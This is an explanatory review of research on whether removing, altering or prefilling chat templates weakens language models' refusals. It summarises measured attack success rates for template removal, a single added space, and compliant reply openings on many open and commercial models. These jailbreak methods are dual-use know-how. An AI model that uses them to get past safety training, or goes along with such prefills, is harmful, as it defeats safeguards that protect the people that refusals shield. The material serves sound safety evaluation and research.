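# Whether raw completion access undermines safety properties tied to chat templates

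## Chat templates, completions and the levels of access to a model

A chat template is the fixed text format that turns a conversation into the single string a language model reads. Companies train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in a format of this kind, and this training teaches the models to answer questions, follow an operator's policies and refuse some requests. Most users never see the template, because the software between them and the model writes it. Callers with raw completion access can skip the template, send the model any string they like and get back its continuation. Whether a model that refuses a dangerous request inside its template also refuses it outside is an empirical question, as is how much the difference matters given the other ways around a refusal.

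### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A language model works on tokens, the words and fragments of words into which a tokenizer splits text. Given tokens x₁ … xₙ, it computes p(· | x₁ … xₙ), a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks the next token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of how templates affect safety, describes this loop as continuing until the model produces an end token or the text reaches a length limit.

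The first stage of training uses a very large body of documents and produces a base model, which only continues text. Given "How many moons does Mars have?", a base model may well answer, but it may also continue with "How many moons does Jupiter have?", since questions in real documents often come in lists. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Developers format data as conversations and train the model on good replies, then on people's preferences between replies. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the guide to Alibaba's family of language models, distinguishes instruct models, which follow the chat template, from base models, which have never learned it.

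Even after post-training, a chat model only continues a sequence of tokens, as explained in *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. A program may store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a speaker, but the model takes only one input. The list therefore has to be turned into a single string that marks the speaker of each message.

### One question inside a template

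ChatML, a template from OpenAI that Qwen's models also use, does this with two markers and a word for the speaker. When someone asks how many moons Mars has, the model reads six parts in this order:

| Symbol | Part | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| b | Beginning-of-turn marker (a special token) | A marker that opens a turn |
| r₁ | Role token of the person asking | The word "user" |
| m | Message | "How many moons does Mars have?" |
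| e | End-of-turn marker (a special token) | A marker that closes the user's turn |
| b | Beginning-of-turn marker again | A marker that opens the next turn |
| r₂ | Role token of the model | The word "assistant" |

Jiang and colleagues write the whole as

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where x is the string the model reads and ⊕ joins two token sequences end to end. The last two parts, b ⊕ r₂, are the assistant header: they tell the model that its turn has begun. If they are missing, Hugging Face warns, the model may carry on with the user's message instead of replying to it. With them in place the model writes its reply ("Mars has two moons, Phobos and Deimos") and then an end-of-turn marker of its own, at which the software stops. A system message, the operator's standing instructions, goes in front as a turn with its own role token. In a model with a reasoning stage, a marked-off stretch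 of thinking comes between the assistant header and the answer.

A special token is a reserved vocabulary item that ordinary text is not supposed to produce. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,646 tokens. Of these, 151,643 are for ordinary text, and the other three match the markers for the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn. Role tokens, which show whether the system, the user or the assistant is speaking, need not be special. In ChatML, the role is an ordinary word that identifies the speaker because it comes right after the start-of-turn marker, while other templates reserve a token for each speaker.

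Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on tokenizers that convert typed look-alikes into the chat template's real markers. Karpathy compares this to SQL injection, an old attack in which a website runs a visitor's input as a database command. A template can separate speakers only if the software around the model keeps user text from turning into markers.

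The choice of template is also arbitrary, because nothing about a base model determines it. Hugging Face shows two chat models trained from the same base, Mistral-7B, that use entirely different markers, and warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. OpenAI similarly warns that its gpt-oss open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) do not work correctly without harmony, a newer format that adds a developer role and separate channels for reasoning and final answers. Removing the format may weaken a model's refusals, but it may also weaken the answers that an attacker wants.

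### What the caller controls

The interface determines how much of the six-part string a caller can write. This section distinguishes four levels of access, each of which allows everything the previous one does.

| Level of access | What the caller writes | What the server writes |
|---|---|---|
| Messages API | The question | All markers and role tokens |
| Messages API with prefill | The question and the opening of the reply, such as "Mars has" | All markers and role tokens |
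| Raw completion | The whole string: the full template, a different one, or the bare question | Nothing, or one token that opens the sequence |
| The weights | The whole string, and also the sampling settings, the model's internal states and its parameters | Nothing; the caller runs the server |

A messages API accepts a list of messages with roles and applies the template on the server. The caller controls more of the prompt than the table suggests, since the list can include a system message and earlier turns, including assistant turns. But the server closes each of these turns, then opens a new one for the model. Claude 4.6 and later models work only this way, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), the release notes of a toolkit for building AI agents.

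Where the interface allows prefill, the caller can write the start of the last assistant turn, and the model continues from there. This has ordinary uses. For example, a programmer who needs structured data can supply the opening bracket, and the model will probably complete the rest in the right format. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* offers prefill as a beta setting, and another field lets the caller supply text for the reasoning stage.

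With raw completion access, the caller sends a single string instead of a list of messages. In an older interface that Anthropic has since deprecated, programmers typed the labels for the human and the assistant into this string by hand, and could easily omit or change them. To ask the question about Mars, a caller can reproduce the chat template exactly, and the model then receives the same text as it would have from a list of messages. The caller can also send the question alone, or a made-up encyclopedia entry on Mars that stops just before the number.

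The levels describe an interface, and the same model can be offered through several of them. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the manual of a widely used program for running open models, documents a chat interface that applies the template, an option to continue the final message, and a completions interface that takes a plain prompt. Users can also supply their own template through a parameter of the chat interface. So a company that hosts an open-weight model decides which levels its customers get.

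At the first three levels, the provider runs the model and can add safeguards that don't depend on the template. DeepSeek, for instance, lists a content filter among the reasons a response may stop. Raw completion access takes the model out of its usual format but leaves such a filter in place. Someone who has the weights faces no outside filter and can also retrain the model.

### How researchers measure refusal

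The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that yield a harmful answer, as judged by a stated method. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function J that takes a response and a request and returns 1 or 0. They stress that J's output can differ from what researchers want to measure, which is whether an expert applying the stated criteria would call the response harmful. Nearly all the problems with reported attack success rates come from this difference.

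The cheapest judge looks for refusal phrases. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026), a response counts as a success if it is not an error or a block from the provider, contains none of 30 listed phrases and runs to at least ten characters. This costs nothing, which is why the researchers could apply it to some 215,000 responses. It also has no idea what the response is about. The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that reads the response and rates it. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argued for rating how much useful information a response gives, after finding that many reported successes were empty. Their scoring rule is

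z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and s and c rate how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero, and so does a vague and unconvincing non-refusal.

The two kinds of judge can disagree sharply. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreaks (methods for getting answers a model would otherwise refuse) on three small open models, with the same 50 requests for each. One attack translated the request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Phrase matching put its success rate at 96.0%, the highest of the eight, while a judge model following the StrongREJECT instructions put it at 2.7%, the lowest. When the researchers read the final responses of one model, Vicuna, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, so they contained no refusal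 phrase but gave no help.

Template experiments are especially prone to this error because a model outside its format may ramble, extend the question or drift to another topic, and phrase matching counts these replies as successes because they contain no apology. Jiang and colleagues stripped all the control tokens from harmful requests to Vicuna and measured a success rate of 90.6% by phrase matching but 40.4% by a judge model. With the template intact, the judge model's figure was 3.7%, so the effect is still large under the stricter count, though less than half the size that phrase matching alone would suggest. Occasionally, phrase matching undercounts successes instead. In one of their prefill tests on GPT-3.5, it gave 30.2% and the judge model 58.1%, presumably because some replies apologised and then complied.

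Judge models need checking too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses to adversarial attacks and finds that several standard judges did little better than chance. By the paper's counts, people rated 5,205 of those responses harmless. However, one automatic judge had already marked every response in the set as harmful, so the test consists largely of hard cases. In a less selective check, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a judge model agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, and that all five of its errors overstated the attack's success. Judges in both studies counted too many successes, so a judge model's figure is better treated as a rough upper estimate than as a floor. Phrase matching gives an even looser upper estimate.

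The number of tries matters as much as the judge. Many studies count a request as a success if any one of K responses passes. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K

and at p = 0.01 this climbs from 1% for a single try to about 60% for 90. An attack with 90 tries will look much stronger than an attack with one, even if each try is no better.

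### Three claims in one question

"Does raw completion access undermine safety?" runs together three claims:

1. A model's safe behaviour depends on the chat template.
2. People with completion access can exploit that dependence.
3. Completion access adds risk beyond what other methods already allow.

To show that safe behaviour depends on the template, an experimenter has to change only the format and keep the model, requests, sampling settings and judge the same. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses this type of design to compare responses with the standard template, without certain boundary markers, without role tags, with a non-chat template and with only the bare request. The effect of dropping the role tags or the whole template varied from model to model, which is reason to distrust any general claim about "chat models".

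An attacker needs a model that still gives useful answers once it stops refusing, and Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. The attacker also needs a kind of access that exposes the weakness. OpenAI's *Create completion*, the reference page for its remaining completions endpoint, lists only three old models, and a weakness that a laboratory finds in a model's weights is no use to a customer who can reach that model only through messages.

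The claim about added risk is the hardest to establish because it depends on a comparison with what an attacker could do anyway. Chouldechova and colleagues liken careless comparisons of this kind to a drug trial that measures two-year survival in one group and three-year survival in the other. The right baseline is the same model, the same requests and the same number of tries through an ordinary chat interface, where the success rate can be high. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, a small chat model from 2023. None succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries per request, at a common default setting, the judge model counted a success on half of the requests, while the researchers' informal reading put the figure at about 42%. The model is old and weak, so these percentages should not be applied to current models. But if dropping the template had also produced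 harmful answers to half of the requests, its main benefit to an attacker on that model would have been needing fewer tries.

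## What happens when the template is removed or changed

The claim that safe behaviour depends on the template is the easiest of the three to test. In a broad early experiment in 2024, Jiang and colleagues gave 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a standard collection, to eight chat models. Four were open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters (Vicuna, Mistral, Llama-2 and Llama-3), and four were commercial models (GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus). They scored the replies by matching refusal phrases and, separately, with Llama Guard 2, a judge model from Meta. All eight models are now old, so the results are of historical interest, but later work still builds on them.

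The researchers could run the template experiments on only five of the eight models. Google's and Anthropic's interfaces didn't let callers change the format. Neither did OpenAI's, but Microsoft's Azure service offered GPT-3.5 with full control over the prompt, so the researchers used that.

### Dropping the control tokens

Using the notation for the six-part string, a caller who changes the format sends

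x′ = b′ ⊕ r₁′ ⊕ m ⊕ e′ ⊕ b′ ⊕ r₂′

where each primed part is altered or empty and the message m stays as it was. In the most drastic version every primed part is empty and the model reads only m. The other versions put the request into ChatML or into Vicuna's template, which is just the words "user" and "assistant" in capitals, each followed by a colon. In each cell below, phrase matching comes first and the judge model second.

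| Model | Own template | No control tokens | ChatML | Vicuna's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.6% / 3.7% | 90.6% / 40.4% | 52.3% / 37.9% | (its own) |
| Mistral | 24.0% / 22.9% | 65.2% / 55.6% | 12.9% / 9.0% | 10.8% / 4.6% |
| Llama-2 | 0.4% / 0.0% | 17.1% / 12.7% | 5.6% / 3.3% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Llama-3 | 1.1% / 0.0% | 65.4% / 50.0% | 1.3% / 0.2% | 1.2% / 1.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6% / 6.3% | 86.5% / 76.9% | no result | 86.2% / 77.7% |

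Llama-3 refused nearly all requests inside its template, but without it, the judge rated its answers to half of the same requests as harmful. The change was even larger for GPT-3.5 and much smaller for Llama-2, even though Llama-2 is an older model from the same company as Llama-3.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the probabilities behind these counts. For 50 requests, they measured how likely the first ten tokens of a harmful reply were with and without the control tokens. Dropping the control tokens raised the probability by a factor of about 10¹⁰, or about ten per token. The success rates are a better guide than this factor, because a reply that starts with a probability of one in a trillion would still appear only once in a hundred tries, and a few extreme requests can dominate an average of ratios.

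### Vicuna's missing harm

Vicuna's row is unusual for its wide gap between phrase matching and the judge, which Jiang and colleagues don't explain. The gap consists of replies that were neither refusals nor harmful, and were probably rambling or off topic. These replies fell from roughly 50 points without any template to 14 with ChatML, which is unfamiliar to Vicuna, and the phrase-matching figure dropped to 52.3%. The judge's figure barely moved, so the unfamiliar template left about as much harm as no template.

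A much newer model, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, shows the same problem in a more extreme form. *ASCII Attack* (2026), a study of harmful requests disguised as art criticism, includes a side experiment that ran 640 prompts through the model, once with the template and once without. Half the prompts were attacks and half were plain questions on the same topics. The template adds only fifteen or sixteen tokens, but without it, 76.9% of the replies to the attack prompts were degenerate, meaning empty, very short or stuck in a loop, compared with 0.3% with it. Without the template, 75.3% of the replies to the plain questions were also degenerate.

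Because of this collapse, phrase matching showed an apparent template effect of 52.5 percentage points. Judge models did better but also gave misleading results. Llama Guard 3 rated the attack as successful 1.6% of the time with the template and 19.7% without it, but 82% of the replies it flagged without the template were degenerate. With another judge, the measured success rate fell from 25.6% to 13.4% when the template was removed. The researchers concluded that the experiment could not measure the template's effect on harm.

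This casts some doubt on the ChatBug result. Jiang and colleagues used an earlier version of Llama Guard and report no screening for degenerate text, so some of the 50.0% for Llama-3 may be gibberish too. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) shows Llama-3 without its template repeating one meaningless phrase in reply to a harmful question, and reports that its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, fell by 30.2%. The increase that ChatBug reports, from zero to half, is probably real, because misjudged gibberish would have to be very common to account for all of it, but the exact size is uncertain.

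### Another model's template

In the ChatBug table, Llama-3's attack success rate stayed low when ChatML's markers replaced its own, at 1.3% by phrase matching and 0.2% by the judge. If refusal depended on the exact template tokens used in safety training, the wrong template should have been about as bad as none. Jiang and colleagues conclude that safety learned in one template carries over to others.

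They also checked the tokenizers and found that Llama-3's has no special tokens for ChatML, so it breaks ChatML's markers into fragments of ordinary text. Text that merely looked like a chat between a user and an assistant was still enough to elicit refusals. Mistral refused more often in either borrowed template than in its own.

But refusals do not carry over to a different template in every model. Vicuna gave nearly as many harmful answers in ChatML as with no template, and GPT-3.5 was about as unsafe in Vicuna's template (77.7%) as with none (76.9%). Vocabulary does not explain the difference between models, since Vicuna and Llama-2 share one, yet the judge's figures in ChatML are 37.9% for Vicuna and 3.3% for Llama-2. Some models seem to have learned to refuse in anything that resembles a conversation, and others only in the format they were trained on. It is unclear what in their training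 causes this difference.

Taking the template apart piece by piece gives equally mixed results. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* did this with three small chat models from 2024, using requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful tasks, and HarmBench's own judge model. The figures here are for the models as released, before the retraining that was the study's main subject.

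| What the model reads | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full template | 12.2% | 11.6% | 17.7% |
| Boundary markers removed | 16.4% | 15.7% | 32.4% |
| Role tags removed | 22.3% | 17.8% | 48.8% |
| Plain "instruction" and "response" labels | 35.4% | 17.8% | 33.9% |
| Request alone | 35.7% | 14.5% | 32.1% |

Llama becomes less safe as more of the chat template is removed, and plain labels help it no more than having no template. Gemma's safety barely changes, though it is slightly safer with the bare request than with a damaged template. Qwen is least safe when only the role tags are missing, even compared with having no template. The effects were smaller on a second collection, SORRY-Bench, where replacing the template with plain labels added between 4 and 9 points for each model. These results don't give a single number for how much safety depends on the template.

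### Writing into the reply, and combining attacks

The other half of the ChatBug study leaves the template intact and adds a prefill. The researchers tried a fixed phrase of agreement, an opening tailored to each request, and a set of five openings per request written by a model without safety training. These are the judge's figures:

| Model | Request alone | Fixed opening | Tailored opening | Generated openings |
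|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 3.7% | 89.4% | 88.5% | 95.2% |
| Mistral | 22.9% | 83.8% | 53.9% | 90.4% |
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 36.4% | 20.8% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.0% | 84.2% | 93.5% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 51.0% | 58.1% | 66.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | 83.5% | 83.1% | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | 8.5% | 83.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | 24.2% | 11.0% | 48.1% |

On all four open models, the fixed opening alone was a more effective attack than removing the template, though Llama-2 was again the most resistant of the four. On GPT-3.5, removal worked better, at 76.9% against 66.0% for the best opening. So in 2024, a customer who could write the start of the reply usually already had a better attack than one who could only strip the markers, and the model kept its usual format while it answered.

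Llama-2 was much less resistant when template removal was combined with other attacks. Removal alone succeeded only 12.7% of the time. The researchers then ran three existing jailbreaks on Llama-2 with and without the template, and a judge scored the results. Removing the template raised the success rate of GPTFuzzer, which generates new jailbreak prompts from old ones, from 7.3% to 83.3%. ArtPrompt, which hides a sensitive word in a picture made of characters, rose from 5.8% to 94.0%, and GCG, which searches for a suffix that provokes compliance, rose from 32.9% to 51.2%. For GPTFuzzer and ArtPrompt, the combined success rate was far higher than the sum of the separate rates, so a model that passes a bare template-removal test may still depend heavily on its template to resist cleverer prompts. The warning about degenerate text also applies to these results.

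### Training the weakness away

Jiang and colleagues tried three defences on Vicuna, the most vulnerable of their open models. A reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly and a decoding method that favours safe tokens both did little against prefills. The fixed opening still succeeded 63.3% of the time against the reminder and 90.0% against the decoding method. For the third defence, adversarial training, they built removal, wrong-template and prefill attacks from 60% of the AdvBench requests, trained Vicuna to refuse each one, and tested it on the remaining 40%.

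After 20 passes through this data, the attack success rate was 0.0% for removing the template and for ChatML, 1.9% for the fixed opening and 6.4% for the tailored one. This training also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, which rates helpfulness over several turns out of ten, from 6.28 to 6.02. After only 5 passes the score was 6.15, but ChatML still worked a third of the time and the tailored opening 30.8% of the time.

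The paper's evidence for a trade-off between safety and helpfulness is thin. The two weaker defences lowered MT-Bench scores about as much (to 6.07 and 5.93) but improved safety far less. When the researchers mixed ordinary instructions into the training data, one run scored 6.36, higher than the untouched model, and the fixed opening succeeded only 17.3% of the time. Another run scored 5.26, and the same opening still worked half the time. Results this variable reflect the training recipe as much as any general rule about safety. The near-zero figures also come from tests that used the same kinds of attack as the training data, so they don't show that Vicuna would refuse in a format absent from its training.

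### One space too many

During an unrelated experiment, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) accidentally left a single space at the end of Vicuna's template and noticed that the model had begun to answer harmful requests. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, they deliberately added the space to the templates of eight open models and three larger versions, and tested them on 100 requests from AdvBench.

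| Model | Normal template | One space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| MPT-7B | 15% | 21% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% |
| Guanaco-13B | 12% | 93% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 0% |

The paper counts six of the eight smaller models as broken. Four is a fairer count, since Falcon already complied with most requests and MPT's six extra successes could be due to chance. These figures come from phrase matching, but the researchers read 80 of the replies and agreed with its classification of 74.

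Lin and colleagues explain this effect by how tokenizers handle spaces. Nearly every English word follows a space, so tokenizers fold the space into the word, and a space is rarely a token on its own. When the researchers ran 10,000 web documents through each model's tokenizer, they found that the token after a lone space was most often a number. Adding a space after the assistant header therefore makes the model more likely to begin with a number, and a reply that opens with "1." is more likely to become a list of steps than a refusal. The replies fit this explanation, since no model began with a number under the normal template and many did once the space was added.

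Llama-2 resists the added space because it always produces a space as its first token, so the addition matches its normal output. Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by training two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 ordinary instructions, with a space before every answer for one copy only. Neither copy received new safety training. The attack succeeded 23% of the time on the copy trained with the space and 99% of the time on the other, though other punctuation marks still broke the first copy.

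The space has to come after the assistant header, outside the text a user types. It is a prefill of one meaningless token, so it is a problem for callers with prefill or completion access and for any engineer who types a template by hand.

### Is it the base model underneath?

One simple theory that would explain all this is that post-training adds a polite assistant on top of the base model, the template activates that assistant, and removing the template restores the base model's behavior. If so, raw completion access to a chat model would be equivalent to access to its base model.

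Llama-2 still produced a refusal phrase 82.9% of the time when sent bare requests with no control tokens, which counts against the idea that refusal depends on the template. This evidence isn't quite decisive, because base models also refuse some harmful requests. They learn from documents in which people decline to help, and more recent documents include refusals by earlier chatbots. A refusal outside the template might therefore come from safety training that carries over, or from what the base model learned in pretraining. Separating the two requires giving the base model the same bare requests, a control that most template studies lack.

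In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) put 210 harmful questions to the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Given a complete question, the base model ended the text almost at once and wrote nothing of substance, so its attack success rate was zero. Without its template, the chat version gave answers that the judge model scored as at least slightly harmful 32.9% of the time. When the researchers left the questions as unfinished sentences, the base model continued them and produced harmful text.

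On complete questions, the chat model without its template was more harmful than its base because it still treated a bare question as something to answer. The base model scored zero because it didn't answer, so its score doesn't show whether it would be willing to help. Gemma 4's loops resemble neither an assistant's reply nor a sensible continuation of a document. Taking a chat model out of its format therefore doesn't bring back the base model. The chat model may go on acting as an assistant, with or without its refusals, or it may break down.

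### Models of 2025 and 2026

Shen and colleagues repeated the ChatBug format tests on six small models, using the same 520 AdvBench requests and the same substitute templates, ChatML and Vicuna's. With the normal template, the attack success rate was below 3% for five of the models and 11.7% for DeepSeek-7B. The paper's table and text are inconsistent about which column corresponds to which substitute template.

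| Model | Template deleted | Substitute templates | Loss of MMLU accuracy after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 73.1% | 12.9% and 26.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.1% | 5.8% and 1.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.9% | 1.0% and 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 21.5% | 19.4% and 27.1% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.5% | 56.7% and 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.8% | 1.4% and 7.9% | 22.7% |

Llama-3 behaves much as it did in 2024, which supports the original result. Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the only models from 2025, depend on the template less than Llama-3 does. So does the older Llama-2, so age doesn't explain the difference. The researchers scored replies with an improved form of phrase matching, which agreed with human labels on 88.3% of a sample. That sample came from their own attack, which keeps replies coherent, so the figure is weak evidence of the method's accuracy on gibberish.

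Qwen3-8B shows the opposite pattern to Llama-3, in that deleting the template had little effect but replacing it had a large one. One of the two replacements is ChatML, the format Qwen's models already use, so something other than the markers must have changed, perhaps the system message or the settings for the reasoning stage. Until someone identifies that change, these two figures are weak evidence about templates.

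Kim and colleagues found that removing the template roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B, from 16.7% to 32.9%, but lowered it for Qwen3-4B, from 42.4% to 24.3%. Any answer with a harm score above zero counted as harmful. Qwen3-4B tends to reinterpret a harmful request as a safe one instead of refusing it, and some of those replies may have scored just above zero. Human raters put the untemplated Llama rate at 24.8%, below the judge's 32.9%. Even so, the Qwen3-4B result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's safety lies in its template.

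There is little evidence on larger models. Shen and colleagues tested six models of 13 to 70 billion parameters, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, but pooled template changes with prefills. The best of the six ChatBug variants averaged 22.3% on these models, so deletion alone should have averaged no more than that. On the six smaller models, the best variant averaged about 63%. Larger models may therefore depend less on their format, though four of the six larger ones are Llama-2 or Qwen2.5 models, whose smaller siblings were already fairly resistant to deletion. Among models released in 2026, Gemma 4 31B seems to be the largest with a published removal test, and that test ended in loops. There appears to be no published measurement of template removal on the largest open-weight models of 2026, or on any current commercial model.

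## What happens when the caller writes the start of the reply

Researchers have tested prefills on much larger and newer models than those they used to test template removal. The weakness the ChatBug tests found in small open models also appears in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Fixing the first tokens

Let x be the string the model reads, up to and including the assistant header. In ordinary use, software draws each token of the reply from P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), so the opening comes from the model too. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define a prefill as a sequence ŷ₁ … ŷₖ that the caller substitutes for the first k tokens. The first token that the model generates is then

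yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ)

where ~ means "drawn from". The model itself is unchanged. Safety training may have made a compliant opening extremely unlikely, but this no longer helps, because the model doesn't have to produce the opening.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time, and never goes on to help after that. The other 1% of the time it starts to comply, and once it has started, it turns back only 10% of the time. Without a prefill, the probability of a harmful answer is

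P(comply | x) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009

or just under 1%. If the caller supplies the compliant opening, only the last factor remains, and the probability is 90%. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, measure the effect of a prefill as the difference between these two probabilities:

P(comply | x, ŷ₁ … ŷₖ) − P(comply | x)

which here is 0.90 − 0.009 = 0.891, or about 89 percentage points.

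Now suppose that the developer retrains the model in one of two ways.

| Invented model | Starts to comply | Turns back after starting | Harmful answers, no prefill | Harmful answers, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1% | 10% | 0.9% | 90% |
| Retrained to open with a refusal more often | 0.01% | 10% | 0.009% | 90% |
| Retrained to turn back more often | 1% | 80% | 0.2% | 20% |

The second model gives by far the fewest harmful answers to ordinary requests of the three, but it is as vulnerable to prefills as the original. So a low rate of harmful answers to ordinary requests is poor evidence that a model resists prefills.

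Some real models behave much like the invented one. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) started the replies to harmful AdvBench requests with one short phrase of agreement. Refusals fell from 100% to 3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 98% to 24% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 100% to 15% on Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. Refusals were counted by phrase matching, but a check of the smallest model's replies found coherent harmful content in 94% of those that weren't refusals. Unlike in the toy example, the choice of compliant opening mattered. Across the six affirmative openings Kwon tried, the refusal rate ranged from 0% to 37%.

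### Early prefill attacks

Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) tested one of the earliest versions of this attack in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*. They reasoned that a model would have trouble switching to a refusal in the middle of a sentence that had already begun to comply, so they used a helper model to write openings that agreed to the request and stopped partway into the first step.

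The researchers read the replies themselves and found that the 7B version of Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 0.4% of 485 plain requests. Starting the reply with a phrase of agreement raised this to 35.3%, and adding an unfinished first step raised it to 90.9%. Vicuna, which had much weaker safety training, gave harmful answers about 85% of the time after the phrase of agreement alone, and adding the first step made almost no difference.

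The success rate was 90.9% when labelled by a human but only 66.2% when labelled by Llama Guard. Judge models usually count too many successes, but Llama Guard often labelled a harmful answer safe if it also contained an apology or a warning. The human count was generous because the one researcher who labelled the replies counted any substantial harmful content as a success, even if the model later backtracked. Vega and colleagues add that some successful answers were vague or possibly wrong, so their figures measure compliance better than usefulness.

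The next year, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) showed that prefills also worked on commercial models, through an interface that Anthropic then offered to customers. On a set of 50 requests, with GPT-4 as judge, a prefill alone succeeded 64% of the time on Claude 3 Opus with one try and 96% with ten. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 36% and 66%. The paper is better known for a 100% success rate on every Claude model it tested, but that figure required a long manipulative prompt as well as the prefill, and up to 100 tries on the most resistant model, Claude 2.1. Some of the responses counted as successes on Claude 2.1 only repeated the empty outline in the prompt.

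*Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) tested how much wording matters in this already well-known attack. It compared three forms of the same sentence of agreement: unchanged, with a colon and a line break at the end, and rewritten as a title. On Qwen3-8B, adding just the colon and line break raised the success rate from 61% to 98%. When an attacker could try all three forms on each of 100 requests, the success rate was 99% on Qwen3-8B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 22% on Gemma-7B.

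Qwen3-8B was the least likely of the three to comply with an unaltered request and the most likely to comply after a prefill, much like the second model in the toy example. Gemma-7B often began to comply and then refused, even when this made the reply incoherent. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that this behavior may explain its resistance, though they didn't measure how often each model switched to refusing.

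The whole prefill experiment, on all three models, took about seven hours of computing on one high-end chip. The GCG suffix search took about 64 hours and did little better than a plain request on Llama and Gemma. A hybrid method, which searches for the best string to place at the start of the reply, reached 31% on Gemma but did worse than the simple prefills on the other two models. So an attacker who can write the start of the reply usually has little reason to run a search.

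### Fifty open-weight models

In the largest study so far, Struppek and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested 50 open-weight models from six developers. They used ClearHarm, a set of 179 plainly harmful requests that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The study used 23 types of prefill. Some promise to help, some imitate a system message that grants permission, and others cite an invented publication, announce a list of steps or scramble the text. A version of Google's Gemma 3, edited so that it no longer refuses, wrote most of the prefills. Each type had five versions, so there were 115 prefills for every request.

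Two judge models then rated each reply without access to the prefill. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored how much the reply would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as harmful. Qwen3Guard labelled each reply as harmful or not. In the main figures, a reply counts as a success only if both judges rated it harmful.

Let S(r, a, v) be 1 if the reply to request r, with version v of prefill type a, passes both judges, and 0 otherwise. The study reports two success rates:

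best single type = maxₐ (1/179) Σᵣ maxᵥ S(r, a, v)

any attempt = (1/179) Σᵣ maxₐ,ᵥ S(r, a, v)

For the "best single type" figure, an attacker picks one prefill type for the whole set of requests and gets five tries per request. For the "any attempt" figure, the attacker gets all 115 tries per request and needs only one success. Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without a prefill and split the replies into 23 groups of five, so each figure has a baseline with the same number of tries.

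| Model | No prefill, 5 tries | No prefill, 115 tries | Best single type, 5 tries | Any attempt, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
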